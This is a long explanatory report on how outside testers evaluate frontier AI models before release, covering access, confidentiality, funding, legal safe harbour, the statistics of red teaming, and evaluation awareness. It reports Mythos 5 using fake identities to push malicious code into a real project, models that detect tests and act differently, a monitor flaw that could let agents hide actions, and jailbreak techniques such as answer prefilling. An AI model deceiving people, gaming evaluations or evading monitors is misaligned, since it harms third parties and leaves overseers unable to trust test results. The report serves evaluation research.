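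Other testers have published less about how long they had. Futurum reports that Apollo Research, like the UK AI Security Institute, examined GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reported that the institute also tested Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In November 2026, the institute, METR and an organisation called Frontier Design tested Mythos 5.2 before its release.

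### What has changed since 2024

There was much less outside testing two years earlier. In 2024, AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracked the safety practices of AI companies, surveyed which companies were giving evaluators access to models before release. It found that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. Many people in the field had believed that METR had a standing arrangement with the leading developers.

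At that time, the survey found only one recent case of a developer sharing an unreleased model with an independent organisation that measured dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind had apparently given the British institute access to two Gemini models, but with their safety training in place and without permission to fine-tune them. The survey listed "currently nothing" for OpenAI and Anthropic. It did not count red teaming by individual experts, which several developers were doing. According to the survey, these experts each spent about ten hours with a model, whereas an evaluation team might use tests that had taken 10,000 hours to develop.

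By 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving METR unreleased models and letting it see the models' reasoning. Anthropic says it gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. It still runs most of its evaluations itself. A tester's access to one model doesn't guarantee access to the next.

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with configurations the public never saw and internal security information. But in September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it first, and said that no organisation outside the US had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing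 of an Anthropic model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them.

Access soon returned, and in October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The institute's access depends on voluntary agreements, so it has little recourse if a developer or the US government changes its mind.

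### Why developers limit access

One reason to limit access is security. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a new jailbreak found by a tester is also useful to criminals, so developers need strict controls over who can see what. A stolen copy of a powerful model would be worse. OpenAI encrypted the snapshots of GPT-6 Astra and isolated its development systems more strictly after finding that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. The White House gave a similar reason for its request; an official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said the government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before foreign partners received the models.

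Testing can also be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, the British institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in cyber tests, 17 of which involved Mythos 5. In one case, an AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic accepted that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, and it paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened containment and monitoring.

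Developers also have commercial secrets to protect. Early access can reveal what a product will do and when it will come out, and a leaked recording of a model misbehaving would embarrass the developer. The model's raw reasoning is especially sensitive because a competitor could use it to train its own model. Anthropic already tries to stop outsiders from training models on Claude's answers.

Unfinished models are awkward to share because they may need special equipment and staff to run, and findings about them can quickly go out of date. Anthropic said working with METR required significant scientific and engineering support.

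METR thinks it reasonable for a developer to protect technical details, and the blog AI Lab Watch accepts that early sharing makes leaks more likely. But the blog argued that evaluators should have somewhat deeper access than ordinary users. If skilled evaluators can't get dangerous help from a model with its filters and safety training removed, the public probably can't get it from the protected version. Someone else may still find a better jailbreak if the evaluators have failed only against the protected version. The blog also couldn't see why API access to an extra version should be hard to provide, even if closer cooperation is difficult.

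The argument about unfinished models is a good reason to test more than once. Developers can use early testing to learn which safeguards a model needs, and a second round on the final version to check whether they work. A developer that offers only the first round can't fairly dismiss bad results because the model was unfinished and still take credit for good ones.

Security is a stronger objection, but it mostly supports choosing testers carefully and containing the model better. The British institute saw Mythos 5 attack a real project because it had removed the safeguards and connected the model to the internet. It might have missed the behaviour with weaker access, but it might still have seen it in a properly sealed copy of the internet, without putting a real project at risk. Some questions require access to more than the model. METR says that outsiders can't tell from ordinary pre-release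 tests whether a model is merely learning to hide its misconduct from the developer's monitoring, because checking that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

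## Confidentiality, payment and the right to publish

Testers with deeper access have more information to keep confidential. Developers usually have testers sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what they may repeat and to whom, before sharing an unreleased model. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. These show what a tester can be asked to accept, but OpenAI called them illustrative, so another tester's terms may differ.

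### What is secret, and for how long

The excerpts define confidential information broadly. It includes whatever the tester learns about OpenAI's business and technology, the tester's work for OpenAI, the terms of the agreement, and the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the date the tester wants to publish. The usual exceptions cover information that is already public or that the tester legitimately had from elsewhere.

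Each snapshot counts as a model for this purpose, so a launch doesn't free testers to discuss earlier versions. If an early snapshot explains how to make a poison and the launch version refuses, a tester might be free to write about the refusal but would need OpenAI's permission to publish the explanation that prompted the fix.

In one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets. The terms for individual experts could be stricter. When OpenAI recruited for its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it told applicants that projects were often under NDAs or might stay confidential indefinitely. Members could still publish their other research.

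METR (2026) describes how it keeps these promises. When a developer gives it an unreleased model, METR invents an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and staff use the name even with colleagues who know which model it is. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can read what the model writes. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. Staff also learn not to confirm that METR lacks access to something, because a few such denials would reveal what it does have.

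Under METR's policy, staff should also base any comments about developers on public information. They may say that one company's model did better than another's in METR's tests, but except in official statements, they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company is close to a particular ability. A journalist seeking an informed opinion about a developer may therefore get very little from the people who know its next model best.

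### Who approves the text

Under OpenAI's terms, testers may use their work in research and teaching if the use isn't commercial, reveals nothing confidential, and has OpenAI's written approval before publication. The company says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. An accuracy check can be useful, since a tester may have misunderstood how a model was set up. But the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval, and a disagreement about what a result means can easily look like a factual error.

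METR discloses at the start of its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. Readers might expect lawyers to look for trade secrets, but review by communications staff is more awkward because their job includes protecting the company's reputation.

According to Lucas Sato, who works at METR, the redactions in the GPT-5 report covered details of the checklist that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and thought the review was reasonable for a public report that wasn't meant as formal oversight. Readers can't check whether the redactions affected the conclusions, but they know what kind of material is missing.

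METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had less freedom when they tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose those redactions independently. They did publish that they had accepted this restriction, along with some serious findings, including a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. Readers of the summary still can't tell whether any particular gap is a redaction.

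SecureBio tries to settle the matter by following AEF-1, a general standard it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Developers see its reports in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. That statement is especially useful because readers can't judge a redaction's effect by its length, and removing one sentence can mislead them more than removing ten pages of technical detail.

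Such rules bind a developer only if it agrees to them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* shows that publication rights were still in dispute in October 2026.

### Whom a tester can warn

A tester who finds something dangerous will normally report it to the developer, but may then think the developer isn't taking it seriously enough. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who tested GPT-4 in 2022, faced this problem and later described it in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* and in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast.

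Labenz's company, Waymark, was an OpenAI customer and got an early look at the model in August 2022. He was so struck by it that he asked to join any safety review, and OpenAI added him to its red team. He spent two months on the work, about 80 hours a week. The first version he tested would help with almost anything. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it eventually suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named some of them.

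OpenAI later supplied a version it expected to refuse unsafe requests. Labenz got it to comply by writing the first few words of a cooperative answer and letting the model continue. He asked whether OpenAI had set conditions for releasing GPT-4 and whether it had a plan for controlling its successors. The staff were friendly but said they couldn't share that.

Labenz told OpenAI that he thought GPT-4 was safe enough to release, but he was worried about the next model. He told the staff that he felt he had to take his concerns to someone above them, and by his account they neither encouraged nor forbade it. He then consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who advised him to speak to a member of OpenAI's board. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, and promised to look into his concerns.

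Another tester told OpenAI about these conversations. The red team's organisers told Labenz on a video call that they had heard he was talking to people outside the company, and they removed him from the project. The board member then wrote that he had been accused of "indiscretions" and that she would pursue the matter internally.

Both versions of the story come from Labenz, so they give OpenAI's side only as he remembers it. He admits that retelling may have changed his memory of the conversation with the board member. OpenAI also had an understandable complaint, because he had described an unreleased model to several outsiders, which would have broken the secrecy terms that OpenAI published in 2025. Speaking to a board member is much easier to defend, since the board was responsible for overseeing the company.

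Labenz later decided that OpenAI had been more serious about safety than he had feared. It launched ChatGPT with a weaker model than GPT-4, and the safeguards were far better than those he had tested. He wrote to OpenAI that he was glad, but that keeping testers so uninformed was a mistake because it might radicalise some of them. He says OpenAI replied that it had learned a lot and would do some things differently. If the staff had told him a little about their plans in 2022, he might never have gone to his friends.

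OpenAI's published terms would not clearly help a tester in the same position today. They permit disclosures required by law or a court order, provided the tester tries to limit what is disclosed and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. That would cover a subpoena, but not obviously a tester who voluntarily warns a regulator about a dangerous model. Similarly, METR had no right to share findings from its early work on GPT-4 outside OpenAI, which is one reason it says it did not audit the model.

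### Fees, free access and other ties

OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline payment. It says no payment depends on the results. This rules out a bonus for favorable findings, but a tester hoping for another contract may still want to avoid displeasing the client.

Bug bounty participants get paid only if they find something, so they have little reason to go easy on the developer but do have a reason to exaggerate. Bounties also reflect the developer's priorities. For example, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes general ways around its content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety, such as a prompt that makes the model use rude language.

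Some testers are unpaid. Labenz heard that others on the GPT-4 red team were getting $100 an hour, but nobody offered him money and he didn't ask for any. He could afford to drop everything else for two months. Most people can't, so a programme that relies on volunteers will tend to attract people who are well-off or unusually committed.

Labenz worked for free, but he still wasn't independent of OpenAI. OpenAI featured Waymark on its website, which made him and his team proud, and he says he stayed quiet for a year partly because he didn't want to damage the relationship. In 2022 he had reported a prompt that made GPT-4 try to trick people into revealing personal information, and it still worked on the public model for much of 2023. He kept quiet about that too, though he also had a better reason, because he didn't want to teach criminals the trick.

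METR has gone further than most in avoiding developers' money. It takes no compensation for its risk assessments, and its funding policy rules out donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It is funded mainly by philanthropy, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from developers, and a developer that withdrew this would disrupt METR's own research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

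SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without payment. It states in each public report whether it received funding. Readers can then judge the risk of bias in each case, although disclosure doesn't remove it.

### Dependence on one developer

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare the position of AI assessors with that of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and it overlooked signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing that found such incentives push findings in management's favour, even without dishonesty. An AI assessor might also own shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope for a job there.

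Their remedy is a common fund, paid for by the leading developers and run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI. For companies investing between $19 billion and $100 billion, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million, close to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Assessors would have to move on from a company after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting attempts to interfere with their work.

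The proposal would largely remove testers' fear of losing a client, because no single developer would be the client. Rotating assessors would lose some useful experience, since an organisation that has tested four of a company's models understands the fifth better than a newcomer does. The larger problem is that a developer could still refuse to share its model with an assessor it disliked. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors need sufficient access, but a fund can't provide that unless developers have agreed to accept the assessors it picks or the law requires them to.

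METR raised $71 million, which slightly weakens the case for urgency, since Koivula and Tlaie thought philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the field. But METR is well known, and a new or less famous organisation might not be able to raise enough to refuse developers' money.

### Why testers need secrets too

A developer usually runs the model on its own computers, so it can in principle read every question a tester sends. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that this undermines the test. They describe a conflict that arises when each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator may need details of the model's training, while the developer wants to watch the evaluator's activity to check that it stays within agreed limits.

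A developer that sees the test questions might train its next model on them, perhaps by accident. That model would then score well because its training data included the test. Knowing only the method can be enough to inflate a score. If a developer knows that an evaluator will measure the share of dangerous requests a filter catches, it can make the filter block nearly everything, which would earn an excellent score but make the product refuse harmless requests too.

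Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal. Some of the company's cars had software that detected official emissions tests from the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and engine running time. The emission controls worked differently the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it generally knows when one is happening and controls the model throughout.

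One safeguard is "zero data retention", a promise by the developer not to store what the tester sends. OpenAI says it offered this where needed for GPT-5, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator can verify such a promise. As a precaution, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" collection and kept their fully private one away from the company's servers.

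SecureBio has a more practical defence. It checks whether a model does suspiciously better on the questions SecureBio shares with developers than on those it keeps secret. It also plants distinctive strings of text in its tests to search for leaks. It reports only overall scores, so that developers can't tell which questions the model got wrong. These measures can reveal some cheating afterwards, even if they can't prevent it.

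Bucknall and colleagues also consider using a neutral intermediary that could see everything, or hardware that keeps each side's secrets from the other. One hardware prototype still revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. An intermediary needs no new technology, but both sides would have to trust it and developers would have to give up some control.

There is a reasonable argument for letting developers see more of how testers work. After the Alignment Research Center tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could get much of the same benefit by giving testers better access and more information. Testers might waste time rediscovering things the developer already knows, but their results would be more independent.

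### Testing without an invitation

Researchers who test a public model on their own initiative sign no NDA, but they accept the product's terms of service when they open an account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of leading developers prohibited much of what a safety researcher would want to do, such as getting around a model's refusals. These terms make sense as a defence against criminals, but they also let a company close a researcher's account or sue the researcher.

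Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one artist's account without warning or explanation while he was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Such researchers lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. Many researchers preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack on their own computers.

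American law adds further risks. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. It isn't clear how either law applies to a cleverly worded prompt, but when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's probing of its model amounted to hacking. In a talk on *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre also mentioned the worry that annoying a developer might keep a researcher from getting a job there.

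Several companies protected people who reported ordinary security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. These protections generally didn't cover flaws in a model's behaviour. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's disclosure rules. Those rules usually require researchers to report a flaw privately and wait about 90 days before publishing. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a commitment to try not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and to offer a fair appeal if the company does. Universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

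The protection would have limits, because a company can't promise immunity from prosecution, and in some places generating certain images is a crime even as a test. A criminal caught misusing a model might also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would cover only people who had followed the rules, so a false claim would fail once somebody examined what the person had done.

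In March 2024, researchers published an open letter calling for these protections. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reported more than 200 signatories, and the Federation of American Scientists (2024) later counted over 350. The federation noted that leading AI companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but few had kept the promise.

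After reading an early draft of the proposal, and before the letter appeared, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still somewhat unclear. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has since offered outsiders payment for reporting some safety flaws.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that any organisation can adopt. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. CyberScoop reports that they also agree to support researchers if someone else pursues a claim over authorised work. This covers much of the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but only for companies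 that choose to join, so researchers still have to check each developer's terms before testing its model.

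## What a round of testing can and cannot show

Testers can prove far more by finding a flaw than by finding none, even if they are free to publish everything. One prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent is enough to show that it can, but another prompt might still work after a thousand have failed.

### How easily testers can miss a rare failure

Some invented numbers show how a rare failure can escape a large team. Suppose 100 testers each work for 10 hours and send 20 prompts an hour, which makes 20,000 prompts. Suppose also that the model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 prompts. The chance that at least one of the testers' prompts produces such an answer is

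1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20,000 ≈ 0.18

The testers have an 18% chance of seeing a failure that occurs about once in 100,000 prompts. The other 82% of the time they finish without seeing it, and a product that receives 10 million prompts a day then fails this way about 100 times a day.

Testers don't know the true failure rate, but they can use a clean record to put an upper bound on it. They commonly use the 95% upper bound, which is the failure rate at which a clean record would still happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the rate p, where n is the number of prompts, gives about 3/n. For the 20,000 prompts here, that is 15 failures per 100,000. At 10 million prompts a day, the testers' clean record is therefore compatible with 1,500 dangerous answers daily.

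More testing helps, but slowly. The red teaming of GPT-5 took over 9,000 hours, which would amount to 180,000 prompts at the same hypothetical pace. Testers would then have an 83% chance of seeing the one-in-100,000 failure. If they saw no failures, the upper bound would still be about 170 failures a day.

The calculation assumes that each prompt is an independent try and that the prompts resemble what real users send. Red teamers deliberately break both assumptions because they are looking for failures. A skilled tester may find in an afternoon a failure that ordinary users would meet once in a million prompts. In that respect, the calculation underestimates how likely testing is to find rare failures.

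Test results can also be too optimistic, because testers tend to repeat what works. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes testers with limited time who kept attacking the same risk area because it easily produced harmful answers. Testing many variations of a few attacks reveals little about other kinds of attack. Members of the public don't choose their prompts at random either. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, thousands of people can copy it, and a failure that was very rare in testing becomes common.

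For safeguards, it may be more useful to report how long they took to break. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. But according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement. AISI can report this improvement without claiming that any model is secure.

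Tests of dangerous abilities have the same asymmetry. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports AISI's warning that such results show only a model's minimum abilities. Sol might have done better with different tools or more time.

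Even a successful attack in testing is limited evidence of what a model could do in practice. AISI tested models without their cyber safeguards, on a network that wasn't a perfect copy of a real one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

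### What testing programmes leave out

The arithmetic applies only to what somebody tested. Some gaps come from the developer's choice of scope. For example, OpenAI explicitly left fine-tuning by customers and image inputs out of GPT-4's system card.

OpenAI later published a separate card for images, the *GPTV System Card*. It explains that images widen the range of risks, partly because new abilities emerge when a model combines pictures with text. Feffer and colleagues mention research in which adding a picture of a bomb to a question about building one made a harmful answer more likely. A developer can reasonably leave out a feature that it isn't releasing yet, but readers shouldn't assume that the experts it thanked for testing the first version also tested the later feature.

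Language is another gap in testing. OpenAI designed and tested most of GPT-4's safeguards in English. Feffer and colleagues surveyed several papers describing attacks that exploit this kind of weakness by prompting a model in a cipher or in a language that was rare in its training data.

Products also change after launch. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) points out that even a flawless evaluation before release captures a single moment in a system's life, and that there is little infrastructure for observing systems in use. Changes can be improvements. For example, OpenAI updated how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, which made any earlier findings on that subject out of date. An update could also introduce a problem that the original testers could not have seen.

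Some harms develop too slowly to appear in a short session. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, false statements may become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users learn to trust it and stop checking. A tester who spends ten hours looking for mistakes won't develop that habit. Testers also can't observe what happens when many employers use the same model to screen applicants and the same people lose out everywhere. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that testing before release can't fully anticipate how a system will behave in complex social settings, and that competition to release quickly discourages developers from evaluating thoroughly.

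A developer's own staff may already be using a model when outsiders begin to test it. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI had been using both models internally under various controls. Internal use has its own risks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case in which a user told an AI agent not to send messages on Slack, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too.

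A company may also be using a newer model internally than the one it is releasing. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for an internal model from a later generation than Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic was about to release. METR's tests of a version of Mythos 5.2 could not have shown what the newer model was doing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that regulatory grey areas and a lack of awareness make such internal use hard to govern, and suggests building secure ways for outside authorities to monitor it.

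### A study of red teaming in practice

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied what companies and researchers do when they say they have red-teamed a model. They collected public reports on six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its language model Gopher, Anthropic's on Claude 1 and Claude 2, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON covering various models. They also classified 104 research papers and read the comments that companies, academics and others sent to the US standards agency NIST when it asked for views on red teaming.

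For each exercise they asked what the testers examined, which risks they looked for, who they were, what resources they had, and what came of the results. The answers had little in common:

| | Some exercises | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | One round (Claude 1, Gopher) | Repeated rounds, with early findings guiding later ones (GPT-4, Bing Chat) |
| Goal | Risks to national security (Claude 2) | Any "harmful" behaviour |
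| Testers | Crowdworkers or people attending an event | Invited experts, or other language models |
| Time | 30 to 50 minutes per task for crowdsourced testers | Six or seven months of continuing work (GPT-4, Claude 2) |
| Published results | All 38,961 attacks (Claude 1) | No specific examples of harmful behaviour |

The research papers varied just as much. Some assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, while others assumed one who could tamper with the training data. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with what Feffer and colleagues call "dissentive" risks, where people disagree about what counts as harmful, as with hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with "consentive" risks, such as leaking private information, which nearly everyone would want to prevent. Feffer and colleagues think this balance draws attention away from the clearer dangers. But academics may publish on different problems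 from the ones companies test privately, so these counts are a poor guide to the companies' priorities.

Every exercise found problematic behaviour, often of a kind that more systematic tests had missed, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The absence of withheld models is partly a result of how the researchers found their cases. They searched for public reports, and a company that abandons a model after testing may never publish one. They acknowledge that they could judge only what companies had disclosed.

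"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" is best known for its criticism that presenting red teaming as an answer to every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. It doesn't claim that the testing is useless. If a company announces that it has red-teamed a model without saying what it tested, what it found and what it fixed, people can mistake the announcement for a stamp of approval. The comments to NIST support part of the criticism, since even companies with experience of red teaming asked for clearer guidance on how to do it.

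Feffer and colleagues also offer questions for future exercises. Before testing, a team should be able to say which version it is examining and how much risk is acceptable. Afterwards, it should say who will see the report and who is responsible for fixing each problem. Their case studies date from 2023 or earlier, and some outside testers now answer several of these questions in public. METR, for example, describes its access to GPT-5.6 Sol in some detail. The criticism applies much less to a report like that than to a bare list of names.

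### OpenAI's own list of limitations

In OpenAI's paper on its red teaming methods, Ahmad and colleagues agree that red teaming is "not a panacea", citing Feffer and colleagues. They then list six limitations and risks.

Four of these concern the resources that testing requires and its side effects. OpenAI lists the risk that a new jailbreak reaches criminals, the head start that testers gain, and the time and money involved, which may keep smaller organisations from testing at scale. It also lists the risk of psychological harm to testers, who have to think like attackers and read disturbing material. This risk is greater for testers who belong to a group that the material targets.

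The other two affect what readers can conclude. Models keep changing after testing, as described above, and people need more and more knowledge to judge the models' answers. As models get better at science, for example, fewer people can tell whether a detailed laboratory protocol would work.

The second problem is that testers can see a dangerous answer without recognising it. If the 100 testers recognised only half of the dangerous answers, their chance of catching the one-in-100,000 failure would fall from 18% to about 10%. Automated testing can send many more prompts, but it still needs a person or a program that can recognise a bad answer.

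OpenAI's list gives little attention to Feffer and colleagues' main complaint, that outsiders often can't tell what happened during testing or afterwards. Ahmad and colleagues come close to addressing it in their conclusion, where they write that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways of holding someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. Without a threshold, two people can accept the same finding and disagree about whether it matters.

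### When the model suspects a test

The argument so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in normal use, but this is becoming harder to assume. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI reported the result in December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

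The 96% figure needs some care, because a model can consider the possibility of a test and reject it, or accept it and behave as it would have anyway. To get closer to measuring an effect, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity review transcripts of automated audits, and had a judge score how far awareness of the test had shaped what the model did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of transcripts Mythos 5.2 reached the level that signals a link to a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

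A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in real use. If it behaves better, a clean test result is too reassuring. But OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI suspects that a model's guess about the purpose of the test helps explain the difference. For instance, a model that thinks it is being tested for persistence might push past a warning it would otherwise obey. The tests were still useful for comparing models, because those that did better in testing also tended to do better in real use.

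Mythos 5's attack on a real open-source project in the summer of 2026 is another example of suspicion accompanying worse behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

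Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may be better trained, or they may be more aware that they are being evaluated, and the test scores fit both explanations.

Sending more prompts would narrow the upper bound in the earlier example, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because a model that recognises the test may recognise it in all 20,000 prompts. Reading the model's reasoning helps only if the model writes down that it suspects a test, and models increasingly don't need to. AISI found that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends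 in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on real use. OpenAI takes conversations from real use, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them. This gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented scenario would, although a simulated tool that returns an odd result can still reveal the test. OpenAI can then compare the results with how the model behaves after release. An outside tester with a few weeks' access to a snapshot usually has no record of real use, and has to rely on the developer to find out whether the test predicted the model's behavior after release.

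## How findings reach the release decision

Outside testers usually report to the developer's staff, not to the executives who decide on the release. By the time a finding can affect that decision, staff have often compared it with company policy and tried to fix the problem. The executives may therefore be judging a model that no longer behaves as the tester described.

### From a tester's report to a fix

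The table follows a finding through OpenAI's programme, based on the account by Ahmad and colleagues and on the company's system cards.

| Step | What OpenAI does | What the tester can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Collects the prompt, the output, the type of risk and a severity rating | Almost everything, since the tester writes the record |
| Policy check | Decides whether a rule covers the behaviour and whether the output breaks it | The explanation of why the behaviour is harmful |
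| Fix | Retrains the model, adds a filter or restricts a feature | Suggestions, and prompts that OpenAI may use in training |
| Retest | Measures whether the behaviour has become rarer | Further attacks, if outside testing is still going on |
| Automated test | Turns some findings into tests it can repeat on later models | The prompts, but not which findings OpenAI picks |
| Release decision | Executives weigh the remaining risk against the benefits of release | Nothing, unless they ask for advice |

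Testers rate severity on a scale, such as low, medium or high, and may add notes on how they chose the rating. For example, a chemist might rate half a recipe "high" and note that the missing half is easy to find, which staff without that training wouldn't know.

The policy check gives the developer the most control. If no existing rule covers a finding, staff have to decide whether to write a new one or change how they want the model to behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, but OpenAI writes the policy, so in practice its view prevails.

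GPT-4o's imitation of its users' voices shows the whole process. A fraudster could exploit this ability, but OpenAI also treated it as an ordinary product fault, because the assistant was supposed to use only a few voices made with actors. OpenAI used those voices in training as examples of correct speech. The separate program mentioned earlier blocks unapproved voices while the model is speaking.

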